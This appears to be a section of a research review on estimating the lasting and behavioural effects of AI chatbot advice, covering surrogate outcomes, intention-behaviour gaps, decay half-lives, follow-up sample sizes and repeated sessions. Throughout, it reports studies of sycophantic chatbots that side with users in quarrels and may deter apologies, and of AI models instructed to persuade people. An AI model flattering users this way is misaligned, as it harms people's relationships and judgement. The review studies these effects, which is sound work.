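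Economists have turned the criterion into a method of forecasting. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term outcomes into a single prediction of the long-term one. They first use a dataset that contains both to learn the average long-term outcome for each combination of short-term results, $\mu(s) = E[Y \mid S = s]$. They then apply that prediction to everyone in an experiment that has only short-term results, and compare the groups:

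$$\text{predicted effect} = E[\mu(S) \mid A = 1] - E[\mu(S) \mid A = 0].$$

Athey and colleagues showed that, in a Californian job-training experiment, employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's three assumptions. Treatment in the experiment must be as good as random, the surrogates must meet Prentice's condition, and the link between surrogates and outcome must be the same in both datasets. The last two could fail for AI advice. Suppose researchers ask people who have just quarrelled how willing they are to make amends, and find out a month later who apologised. If each extra point of willingness goes with eight more apologies per hundred people, the index would predict about four fewer apologies per hundred from the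 0.49-point gap in study 3. But people who are fond of the other person probably give higher ratings and also apologise more. A chatbot can lower the rating without reducing that fondness, and the predicted drop would then be too large.

Hidden common causes of this kind are a problem even when the treatment works entirely through the surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that they can make the forecast too large and even produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the short-term measure but worsens the long-term outcome.

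Online platforms have extensive experience predicting long-term effects from short experiments, because they run thousands of these experiments a year and care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. In 200 tests at Netflix, launch decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months of data 95% of the time. The exceptions mostly involved content quality. When Facebook removed ranking rules against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, those users were more active by most measures after one month but less active after two years.

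This record is encouraging, but it applies poorly to ratings of willingness. The workshop found that the hardest surrogate to beat was usually an earlier measurement of the outcome itself, such as this week's visits as a surrogate for visits in six months. A rating of willingness to apologise doesn't measure whether anyone apologised. Sigerson and colleagues also report general agreement that surrogates work well only among experiments of the same class, and that validating one requires at least some long experiments. In a 21-month test of advertising on the radio service Pandora, methods that relied on observational data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

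### How much of a changed intention reaches behaviour

Willingness to repair is an intention. Across many behaviours, the average correlation between intentions and actions is 0.53 (McDermott, 2016). *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviews 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intentions and researchers had then compared behaviour. The treatments changed intentions by an average $d$ of 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36, so the effect on behaviour was a little over half as large as the effect on intentions.

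In *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a later review, the same two psychologists stress that a correlation does not show how much changing people's intentions would change their behaviour. They are right in principle, but here the correlation would have predicted the change in behaviour well. If a change of one standard deviation in intention produced a change of 0.53 standard deviations in behaviour, as the correlation suggests, a change of 0.66 standard deviations in intention would produce a change of 0.35 in behaviour.

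If the same proportion of study 3's effect carried over to behaviour, the $d$ of 0.26 for willingness to repair would become about 0.14 for actual repair. If half of all quarrels would otherwise end in an apology, that means five or six fewer apologies per hundred quarrels. If the original effect were half as large against a neutral comparator, there would be about three fewer.

This conversion could be wrong for several reasons. Webb and Sheeran selected experiments with a statistically significant change in intention, which tends to inflate the 0.66, so the true proportion may be higher. A treatment can also change behaviour by routes other than intention, in which case the change in intention did not cause all of the 0.36. The proportion also differs between behaviours. McDermott contrasts the result with a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, which found a weaker link for exercise.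 Apologising to a relative is very different from exercising, so a range from a quarter to three quarters would be a better guess than 55%.

### A direct test with AI persuasion

An average across experiments also does not show whether the treatment that changes ratings most is the one that changes behaviour most. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, which reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants rated their support for a real petition, for instance on facial recognition or child poverty, and then talked with an AI model for about seven minutes. The model had instructions to persuade most participants to sign, while a control group discussed a neutral topic with it. Everyone could then sign the petition on a separate website by entering their name and email address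 and agreeing to receive updates from the campaign. The researchers counted only completed signatures.

The persuasive chats raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, and they also raised stated support. But the effect on support did not significantly predict the effect on signing in either experiment. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

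Those two correlations are weak evidence by themselves. With 15 data points, a 95% interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, and with eight, the interval around 0.18 is even wider. The results for individual strategies are more informative. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support but the least effective way to get signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a strategy that could combine all the techniques. Support rose mainly among people who had not agreed beforehand, whereas signing rose mainly among those who had. A partly persuaded sceptic gives a higher rating but may still not sign, while a supporter may need only a little encouragement to sign.

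Some strategies produced no significant change in support, yet all eight raised signing by at least 16 points. If the researchers had measured only attitudes, they would have dismissed strategies that worked. The same could happen with advice about quarrels. Someone who already believes they owe an apology might be persuaded not to send it tonight without changing their view of who was at fault. So Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that sycophantic AI did not increase the blame people placed on the other party does not rule out an effect on what people do.

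Attitudes and behaviour sometimes change together. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI changed political attitudes more than lay people and champion debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations to Save the Children. Together, the two articles suggest that ratings can show whether a conversation has any influence and in which direction, but are a poor guide to which version of it will change behaviour most.

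### The dispute over noise blasts

Researchers studying violent media saw the weakness of ratings early and tried to measure aggression as behaviour. Their most common laboratory measure is the competitive reaction time task. A participant believes they are racing another person to press a button. Whoever loses a round hears a blast of noise, and before each round the participant chooses the volume and length of the opponent's blast. The opponent normally doesn't exist, and the computer decides who wins. Researchers treat louder or longer blasts as more aggressive.

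A session yields a volume and a duration for every round, and the task has no fixed rule for combining them into one score. Researchers can average the volume, average the duration, multiply them, use only the first round, or count how often someone chose the highest settings. In *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014) found at least 13 published ways of calculating a score. When they applied the published methods to data from three studies, effect sizes and statistical significance differed widely. A team that tried 13 independent scores on a treatment with no effect would have a 49% chance of at least one significant result. Real scores from the same rounds overlap, so the chance is lower, but it is still well above the nominal 5%. According to *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms*, a later review counted more than 150 scoring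 strategies.

In reply to criticism of the task, *The competitive reaction time task* (2019) argues that laboratory measures are important because they let researchers draw causal conclusions, and that the task's flexibility lets them test many hypotheses. For example, a study of unprovoked aggression needs the first round, before the opponent has done anything, while a study of retaliation needs the later rounds. The reply maintains that there is little evidence of misuse and recommends preregistration to increase confidence. It also cites evidence that the scores are valid: according to the full title of *Analytic flexibility*, their relations with personality traits vary only "slightly" with the scoring method. *Toward a more valid assessment of behavioral aggression* (2020) used factor analysis to look for a standard scoring method and favoured an existing one, which averages the rounds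 before and after provocation separately.

Preregistration deals with the choice of score, but it doesn't establish that the score stands for violence. The defenders' evidence on personality shows that people with aggressive traits set louder blasts, which is a correlation between the surrogate and something related to the outcome. The same kind of evidence supported extra heartbeats as a surrogate. Parents wanted to know whether a game that raises the volume of noise blasts also raises the number of fights, and an experiment can't show this unless it also records fights. The task also removes much of what restrains people elsewhere, since the experimenter has invited the blasts and the target can't retaliate outside the lab.

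Experiments on AI advice have so far had less trouble with scoring, because a question about willingness to apologise produces one number. Scoring could become a problem again as researchers start measuring behaviour. Deciding whether a letter contains an apology already takes judgement, as in the exploratory analysis by Cheng and colleagues, and a month of someone's messages could be scored in far more than 13 ways.

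### What people said they did after one conversation

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked people weeks later whether they had acted on a chatbot's advice. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about their situation. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

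Eight of the nine chatbot versions dealt with the participant's personal problem. They differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions called for concrete actions, and whether the model received personal details about the participant. In the ninth, the control condition, participants talked about a hobby or interest. A second AI model screened every reply and had the chatbot replace those that might be harmful. Participants filled in questionnaires on mood and health before and after the chat. About 95% returned two to three weeks later to fill them in again and report whether they had followed the advice.

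In the eight advice conditions, 75.6% of participants reported following the advice. Even among those who had described their problem as very severe, 62% reported doing so. The overall figure was 77.7% when the chatbot had access to personal details and 73.6% when it did not. The article's abstract leads with the finding that about three quarters followed the advice.

But 59.5% of those who had only talked about their hobbies also reported following the chatbot's advice. The difference between the groups is 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22). Some of the hobby group were surely telling the truth, because GPT-4o made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange in those conversations too, and someone who bought a board game it suggested, for example, did follow its advice. Others may have misremembered, or said yes because it seemed the agreeable answer.

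A simple calculation shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose that nobody in the hobby group really followed any advice, so that 59.5% of people who do nothing will still say that they did something. If people in the advice groups exaggerated at the same rate, the share $t$ who really followed the advice satisfies

$$t + 0.595\,(1 - t) = 0.756,$$

which gives $t$ of about 40%. If nobody exaggerated, it is 75.6%. The true share could even be below 40%, because people may feel more pressure to claim that they took advice about their health than about their board games.

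People who follow advice might have done the same thing without it. Someone the chatbot told to walk more may already have intended to, which could be why they raised the subject. The hobby group can't show how many people would have acted without the advice, because the researchers asked its members about different advice. A better comparison would give people a list of things that the chatbot recommended to others with the same problem but not to them, and ask which ones they had done anyway.

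Luettgau and colleagues combined the well-being questionnaires into a single score. Straight after the chat, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At follow-up the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). If one unit of the score is roughly a standard deviation, as is usual for such scores, even the first difference was small. Between 6% and 8% of people in each condition moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety, or got noticeably worse, and the rates did not differ between conditions. Reports of acting on personal advice were 16 points more common, but well-being a few weeks later was the same, so high compliance is a poor surrogate for either benefit or harm.

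People who reported following the advice improved more than those who did not, by 0.11 at follow-up, but the corresponding figure in the hobby group was 0.17. In both groups, people who had followed advice also rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better. Tips about gardening are unlikely to do as much good as advice about a marriage. It is more likely that people who are ready to make changes both take advice and feel better, or that some people give favourable answers to every question. A developer who presented the 0.11 difference as evidence that the advice works would therefore probably be misreading it.

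### Demand effects and what to check

Luettgau and colleagues raise the possibility that some participants reported feeling better because they believed the study expected it. This would be a demand effect, in which people work out what the researchers hope to find and adjust their answers, often without meaning to deceive anyone. Random assignment does not remove it, because two versions of a chatbot can give people different ideas about what the study expects. In study 3, a chatbot told one group that their conduct was unacceptable, and they were then immediately asked whether they would apologise. Some of them may have marked a higher number because the exercise seemed to call for it. Such a response produces a difference between the groups but does not last beyond the session.

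Four questions help to judge how far an outcome is from the behaviour it represents.

1. What did the participant do? Marking a scale, describing past conduct and acting are different things, and an act that exists only in the laboratory needs its own evidence.
2. Who observed it? A record or another person can contradict the participant. A questionnaire can't.
3. What did it cost? People give up money, privacy or pride less readily than they tick a box to please a researcher.
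4. Could the participant guess the hypothesis? If so, the answer may reflect the guess.

| Outcome | What the participant did | Who observed it | Cost | Easy to guess? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to repair (Cheng and colleagues) | Marked a seven-point scale | Nobody but the participant | None | Yes |
| Noise blasts | Set the volume for a supposed opponent | The computer | None | Partly hidden by the cover story |
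| Following advice (Luettgau and colleagues) | Recalled the past two to three weeks | Nobody but the participant | None | Yes |
| Petition signing (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Signed a real petition | The petition website | Name, email address, later messages | Yes |

Petition signing does best on the first three questions, but it requires little of participants, who were in a paid study and giving a persuasive AI their full attention. They could also easily tell what the AI was trying to get them to do. The small burden of signing offers some protection against people signing just to be good participants, because they can decline at the last step without anyone objecting.

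In studies of advice about quarrels, the natural observer is the other person in the quarrel. Researchers could ask participants for permission to contact that person two weeks later, for what they describe as a general survey of relationships, and then ask that person whether the participant had apologised. Many participants would refuse, and those in the worst quarrels would probably refuse most often. Researchers should therefore ask for permission before they assign anyone to a chatbot, so that refusals narrow the range of people studied without making the two groups different.

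## Finding out how long the effect lasts

Within minutes of the chat, Cheng and colleagues asked participants how willing they were to repair the relationship. Few people apologise that soon. Most sleep on it, complain to a friend or wait until they next see the other person, and by then some of the chatbot's influence may have worn off. When an effect shrinks after exposure ends, researchers call it decay.

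To measure decay, researchers need to question the same randomly assigned groups again after days or months. The effect has decayed if the difference between the groups has shrunk. If everyone calms down and becomes one point more willing to apologise, the ratings change but the difference between the groups doesn't, so the chatbot's effect hasn't decayed.

### Half-lives

The simplest model of decay has a constant half-life $h$, the time in which an effect falls by half. If the effect is $E_0$ straight after the session, then after time $t$ it is

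$$E(t) = E_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h}.$$

With a half-life of two weeks, a $d$ of 0.26 falls to 0.13 after two weeks and to 0.065 after four. But part of an effect may never fade, for instance because the person learned a fact and remembers it. If the lasting part is a share $p$ of the original effect, then

$$E(t) = E_0\left[\,p + (1-p)\,2^{-t/h}\right].$$

One follow-up can't distinguish a slow decay from a fast decay that leaves a lasting remainder, because it yields one number and the formula has two unknowns, the rate of decay and the size of the remainder. For example, if 36% of an effect remains after 30 days, at least three patterns of decay fit that result.

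| Lasting part | Half-life of the rest | Left after 1 week | Left after 30 days | Left after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | 79% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 13 days | 75% | 36% | 20% |
| 36% | 2 days | 42% | 36% | 36% |

A parent would care a lot about the difference between 0.2% and 36% after six months, and the 30-day result says nothing about it.

A second follow-up can help show whether an effect fades at a constant rate. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a panel study of 2,588 people, tracked the effect of messages about climate change for up to ten weeks. One week after a single message, 32% of the effect remained. If the effect had a constant half-life, it would be about four days, and practically nothing would remain after eight weeks. But 6% to 8% of people were still persuaded at that point. If the two percentages measure the same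 thing, a small part of the effect faded much more slowly than the rest, or not at all.

### Television advertising in election campaigns

Much of the field evidence on decay comes from election campaigns, where researchers can poll large numbers of people every day. In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let researchers randomise when its television ads began in 18 media markets and how many ads each market got. The experiment, reported in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011), used about $2 million of television and radio advertising. Pollsters interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day and conducted a brief follow-up a month after the television campaign ended.

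*The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by the randomised-trial research centre J-PAL, reports that Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the ads aired. In the following week, the effect was −0.17 points. The interviewers never mentioned the ads, so voters had little reason to give answers that would please a researcher. A single-session experiment with these ads would have found a real and fairly large effect, but would not have shown that it disappeared within days.

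The Texas experiment shows that the effect faded quickly but not exactly how quickly. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) estimated the rate by linking about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign to the ads that had run in each person's area. It put the half-life at about four days, with 5% to 10% of an ad's effect remaining after six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the half-life was one to two days, and the study detected no effect after about five days.

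Nobody randomised these ads, so the estimates depend on how well the researchers controlled for everything else that campaigns do where they advertise. The ads had no apparent effect on the roughly 7% of people who never watched television news, which supports the estimates.

Hill and colleagues also fitted several standard forgetting curves to the same presidential data. The half-life was two days with one curve and 11 with another, and the time for an ad to lose 80% of its effect ranged from three days to 28. They preferred the curves that drop steeply and then flatten out, because a cruder comparison of recent and older ads had shown that pattern. Thousands of interviews spread over every day of a campaign still left this much uncertainty, so a half-life based on one or two follow-ups can only be a rough guess.

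County results from the 2000 election are direct evidence that an influence lasting only days can matter if people act within those days. Ads shown the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect on votes per viewing as ads from the preceding six weeks. Hill and colleagues conclude that, below the presidential level, campaign ads gain votes only temporarily. They mention Meg Whitman, who spent $140 million to Jerry Brown's $25 million in the 2010 race for governor of California, mostly on summer advertising, and lost, though a single race proves little.

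### The sleeper effect

An influence usually decays after the session, but sometimes it grows, and an immediate test then understates it. Psychologists call this growth the sleeper effect. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles and varied the supposed source. For example, they attributed an article on whether an atomic-powered submarine was feasible to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

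Immediately afterwards, a net 23.0% of opinions had moved towards the article's position when the source was trustworthy, compared with 6.6% when it was not. The students had learned about the same number of facts either way. Four weeks later, the source's credibility no longer mattered, according to Macmillan's textbook page *The Sleeper Effect*. Hovland and Weiss concluded that the students had gradually stopped connecting the content with its source, so their scepticism faded and they came to accept what they had read.

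The gap between trusted and distrusted sources can also close because the influence of the trusted ones decays. An immediate test understates the effect of a distrusted source only if that source's influence rises over time, and researchers have had trouble producing such a rise. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, who call this effect "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate", ran 16 experiments to find out when it occurs (*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, 1988).

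Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available studies and found that persuasion grew over time only when both the arguments and the reason for discounting them were strong. The growth was larger among people who were able or motivated to think about the message, and when people learned the reason for discounting it after reading it.

A chatbot could meet these conditions. Someone might finish a long, sympathetic conversation, see a notice that the system tends to agree with its users, and discount the advice. A month later, they might remember the supportive opinion but not the reason for doubting it. However, this requires people to discount the advice at first. In study 2b of Cheng and colleagues, participants shifted their judgement of the conflict just as much when they believed an AI had written the reply as when they believed a person had.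 A sleeper effect is therefore more plausible when people are warned about flattery than when they only know that the adviser is a machine.

### AI conversations with lasting effects

The first prominent evidence that a conversation with an AI can have a lasting effect came from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months" (quoted in Nieman Lab). That is remarkably long for one short conversation, if a typical campaign ad loses half its effect in four days.

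Conversations about politics have had less durable effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for a position on a British political issue and questioned some participants again a month later. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots arguing in favour of immigration with a video of a human advocate. Of 5,198 participants, 3,412 returned after five weeks. Both the chatbots and the video still had an effect, and the researchers could not distinguish between the two effects. Like the video, newspaper opinion pieces can have lasting effects without an AI or a conversation. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds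 on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that they moved readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale and that the shift persisted for at least a month.

The longest follow-up so far took place in September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked with AI models, debaters and canvassers in their persuasion contests. On the political issues, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9).

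This does not show that persuasion by humans fades faster. If the humans had also kept 14% of their effect, about one point would have remained, which is well within the interval. Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect.

The one-month and ten-month results are consistent only if decay slows. If 36% to 42% of an effect remains after one month and the half-life is constant, virtually nothing should remain after ten months. Both results would fit if about 14% of the effect lasted and the rest decayed with a half-life of about two and a half weeks. But the two projects used different models and issues, and the interval for the share remaining at ten months runs from 3% to 26%. The researchers also had not preregistered the ten-month follow-up.

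An effect that lasts for months is also hard to dismiss as a demand effect, in which participants tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that participants would be unlikely to do this again months later. A follow-up is therefore useful even for researchers who only want to know whether the immediate result was genuine.

### Why some effects last

None of these studies tested flattery about a quarrel, so any estimate of how long its effect lasts depends heavily on which study we use for comparison. If the effect on willingness to repair in study 3 decayed like that of a presidential ad, with a constant half-life of four days, the $d$ of 0.26 would be practically zero after a month. It would be about 0.1 if it decayed like the effect of an AI conversation about politics, and still 0.26 if it lasted like the effect of the conversations about conspiracy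 theories.

Effects may last because people learn something new. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs had failed because the counterevidence was too weak and too general, so they used an AI that could tailor the evidence to each person's reasons. In the experiments on British political issues, conversations were about 0.3 points more persuasive for each additional checkable claim. But that result concerns the immediate effect, and it doesn't show that the claims made it last.

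A flattering chatbot supplies few facts. If it tells someone they were right not to invite a sibling to a party, it is judging events that the person knows better than it does. When the person thinks about the party again two weeks later, they may reach the judgement they would have reached without the chatbot. On this explanation, the effect of flattery should fade faster than the effect of a well-sourced argument about a conspiracy theory.

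The effect may last longer when the advice is personally relevant. Psychologists distinguish between opinions that people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind and judgements that they update with each message and then store. A stored judgement can remain after the person has forgotten the message. People are more likely to form one when they care about the subject and think hard about it. Hill and colleagues cite an experiment by Dennis Chong and James Druckman in which strong arguments about urban growth changed opinions, but most of the change had faded after 21 days. Only the few people who scored highest on enjoying effortful thinking kept their new views.

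Most people care more about a quarrel with a sister than about urban growth. They also put their case to the chatbot in their own words, and in some older experiments, having people write out their reactions to a message made opinion change last longer. But people who have thought hard about a quarrel may have settled on a view before they open the app, which would leave the chatbot less to change.

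Large effects do not always last longer than small ones. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* raises the possibility that large effects last and small ones do not, and notes that testing this would require large effects from weak arguments as well as strong ones. The advertising data count against it. In a simulated campaign where one candidate ran twice as many ads as the other, the same-day effect was about five times as large in the lower-level races as in the presidential race, but it faded faster. Hill and colleagues suggest that voters who care less about a race are easily moved by whatever they saw last, and just as easily moved back. A large immediate shift in ratings may therefore mean that people held their opinions weakly, rather than that their opinions changed deeply.

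Acting on a belief can also prolong it. Suppose the affirming chatbot persuades someone not to apologise to a brother, and the brother retaliates by skipping a family dinner. The person now has a new grievance and may feel more in the right than they did straight after the chat, even if they have forgotten what the chatbot wrote. In a follow-up, researchers would be right to count this as a lasting effect of the chatbot, because they assigned the advice at random. To observe such chains of events, they would have to recruit people with an ongoing conflict, since imagined dilemmas and quarrels that have ended can't produce them.

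### How many people a follow-up needs

A follow-up has to detect an effect that has probably shrunk, so it needs more people than the original experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a study needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each group. Because $d$ is squared, the number quadruples with every half-life that passes. The table starts from the effect on willingness to repair in study 3 and assumes a half-life of two weeks with no lasting part.

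| Time since the session | Remaining $d$ | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 230 |
| 1 week | 0.18 | 460 |
| 2 weeks | 0.13 | 930 |
| 4 weeks | 0.065 | 3,700 |
| 8 weeks | 0.016 | 59,000 |

These figures include only people who return for the follow-up. About 69% returned in the AI persuasion contests. At that rate, a four-week follow-up would require recruiting about 5,400 people per group. If all of study 3's participants had returned, the study would have had a 74% chance of detecting the remaining effect after one week and a 15% chance after four weeks.

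A null result in a small follow-up is weak evidence of decay. Suppose an experiment starts with 230 people in each group and 100 in each return after four weeks. Even if the effect has not faded at all, the follow-up will give a null result 55% of the time. If all 230 in each group returned, that would fall to 20%, so a null result would be evidence that the effect had faded. But it would barely help to distinguish an effect with a two-week half-life from one that had vanished completely, because a null result would occur 89% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second.

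The contest over charitable donations shows the problem in a large study. The AI had increased donations of a £1 bonus to Save the Children by 14.7 percentage points more than the canvassers had. About four and a half months later, when the same people got another £1 to keep or donate, the difference was 1.4 points (−2.2 to 5.0). Hackenburg and colleagues rightly report that they could no longer detect an effect. But if the difference had faded to 14% of its original size, as the AI's effect on attitudes did, it would have been about 2.1 points, close to the middle of the interval. So although the data rule out that most of the advantage survived, a seventh of it could have.

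Researchers also go wrong when they infer decay from a significant result at the first measurement and a non-significant one at the second, without testing the change between them. If $d$ is 0.26 straight after the session and 0.10 a month later, with 230 people in each group both times, only the first result is significant. But the drop of 0.16 is just short of significance if people's two ratings correlate at 0.6.

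Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by asking about willingness before the chat as well. If that first rating correlates at 0.7 with the rating at follow-up, adjusting for it removes about half of the variation between people, and the four-week follow-up needs about 1,900 people per group instead of 3,700. Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes before each conversation and adjusted for them, which helped them detect an effect of under two points.

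### Dropout, repeated questions and debriefing

Even a large follow-up can mislead if the people who return differ between the groups. Suppose 70% of each group come back, and the people missing from the affirming group are 0.2 standard deviations less willing to make repairs than those who returned, perhaps because their quarrels got worse and they don't want to discuss them. If the other group has no such pattern, the chatbot's effect will look 0.06 smaller than it is, which would hide nearly all of the remaining 0.065. Equal return rates don't rule out this problem, because different kinds of people can drop out of each group.

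In the experiment by Hovland and Weiss, only 61 of 223 students were present on all three occasions, because attendance at the history course was voluntary. More recently, Luettgau and colleagues got about 95% of their participants back to check whether a small dip in well-being had lasted. When many people are missing, researchers can give more weight to returning participants who resemble the missing ones, or recalculate the result under pessimistic assumptions about those missing. Hackenburg and colleagues did both and still found that the AI had an advantage over human persuaders.

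Asking the same question again creates a bias in the other direction. Someone who remembers marking a 3 may mark a 3 again to appear consistent, so an effect can seem to last when the person only remembers their earlier answer. Hovland and Weiss disguised their first questionnaire as a national opinion survey and made the second, given after the reading, look completely different, but the one they handed out four weeks later was identical to the second. Many people will still remember what they marked after a week, though few will after ten months.

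Ethics rules can also shorten an effect. Researchers who instruct a chatbot to take someone's side in a real quarrel should tell the person so before they leave. A follow-up then measures the effect that remains after this correction, which people who get advice at home don't receive. Postponing the explanation until after the follow-up would give a more realistic estimate, but some participants might act on bad advice in the meantime.

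Researchers can avoid repeated questioning by randomly assigning each participant to a single follow-up, for example after one day, one week or four weeks. Comparing the groups then gives the decay curve. Hill and colleagues had a similar advantage because pollsters interviewed a fresh sample of voters every day. However, each follow-up date needs its own full sample. If the budget is limited, it makes sense to start with the one-week follow-up, because it needs an eighth as many people as the four-week one and is closer to when most people decide whether to apologise.

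## Estimating what repeated sessions do

Someone who asks a chatbot about every quarrel may start the next conversation before the effect of the last one has faded. The remainder then adds to the new effect. The total effect depends on how much of each session's effect lasts until the next, and on whether later sessions affect the person as much as the first did.

In the simplest model, each session adds the same effect $e$, and a share $r$ of the total survives until the next session. Right after session $n$, the effect is

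$$E_n = e + re + r^2e + \dots + r^{n-1}e = e\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}.$$

If nothing fades, $r$ is 1 and the total is $ne$. With habituation, each session adds only a share $q$ of what the previous one added, and the total is

$$E_n = e\,\frac{r^n-q^n}{r-q}.$$

The table starts from the effect on willingness to repair in study 3 of Cheng and colleagues ($d = 0.26$) and shows the effect after 12 sessions.

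| Share surviving to the next session ($r$) | Every session adds 0.26 | Each session adds 80% of what the last one did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 3.12 | 1.21 |

A single session provides an estimate of $e$ but not of $r$ or $q$, so study 3 is compatible with every entry in the table, and the largest entry is over a hundred times the smallest.

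The accumulated effect of repeated sessions must level off before the gap between groups reaches 3.12 standard deviations. A gap that large would be about six points on the 1-to-7 rating scale, so everyone in one group would have to mark 1 and everyone in the other 7.

The share $r$ also depends on how often someone uses the chatbot. With a half-life of two weeks, 95% of an effect survives until the next day but only 71% until the next week. Between sessions, a friend who takes the other side may also undo some of the chatbot's influence. The friend has less chance to do this if the person turns to the chatbot instead. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, after three weeks with a sycophantic AI, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

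With habituation, the total effect can fall while use continues. If $r$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.8, it peaks at 0.70 after six sessions, then drops to 0.56 after 12 and 0.20 after 24. Researchers who stopped at six sessions would see only growth, and might wrongly extrapolate it to a year.

To estimate all three quantities, researchers need to measure people immediately before and after a later session. Just before the second session, the effect remaining from the first is $re$. Just after it, the total effect is $re + qe$. If researchers measure only afterwards, they can estimate the sum of $r$ and $q$ but can't tell whether effects last but people habituate, or effects fade but people stay responsive.

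### Whether small effects add up

The best-known argument for accumulation comes from baseball. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, calculated how much of the variation in whether a major-league batter gets a hit comes from differences in skill. Batters succeed about 27% of the time, and their true averages have a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, so the share is

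$$\frac{0.025^2}{0.270 \times 0.730} \approx 0.3\%.$$

Abelson asked psychologists at Yale to guess the figure, and the median of their 61 answers was 25%. They were probably thinking of the long run. Over a season of 550 attempts, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and skill accounts for about 64% of the variation in batters' averages under the same assumptions. Abelson concluded that a single-occasion study can grossly understate an influence that acts repeatedly.

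*Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) applies this to everyday life. Suppose an agreeable student is slightly more likely to have a successful encounter with someone, with a correlation of only 0.05 between agreeableness and success. At 20 encounters a day, she would have 550 in under a month, and her agreeableness should then matter as much for her popularity as a batter's skill does for his results over a season.

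But batters' hits add up while their skill stays the same. The equivalent for AI advice is a chatbot that slightly influences each decision without changing the user. If flattery prevents five apologies per hundred quarrels, someone with one quarrel a month would make about 0.6 fewer apologies a year. The damage would depend on whether the other person forgets an unresolved quarrel or holds it against the user. Funder and Ozer describe a similar case, in which a job leaves someone tired and slightly more irritable every evening. The tiredness is gone by morning, but over two years the extra friction could still harm the person's marriage.

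"The effect accumulates" can mean that a person becomes steadily less willing to apologise, or that the consequences of many brief effects add up. Finding that willingness returns to normal within a day would rule out only the first.

Baseball is also an unusually favourable example. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* shows with a statistical illustration that Abelson's assumptions are restrictive and unlikely to hold in psychological research. Small departures from them can greatly change the long-term effect size, and may even make it smaller than the single-occasion effect size when people don't habituate.

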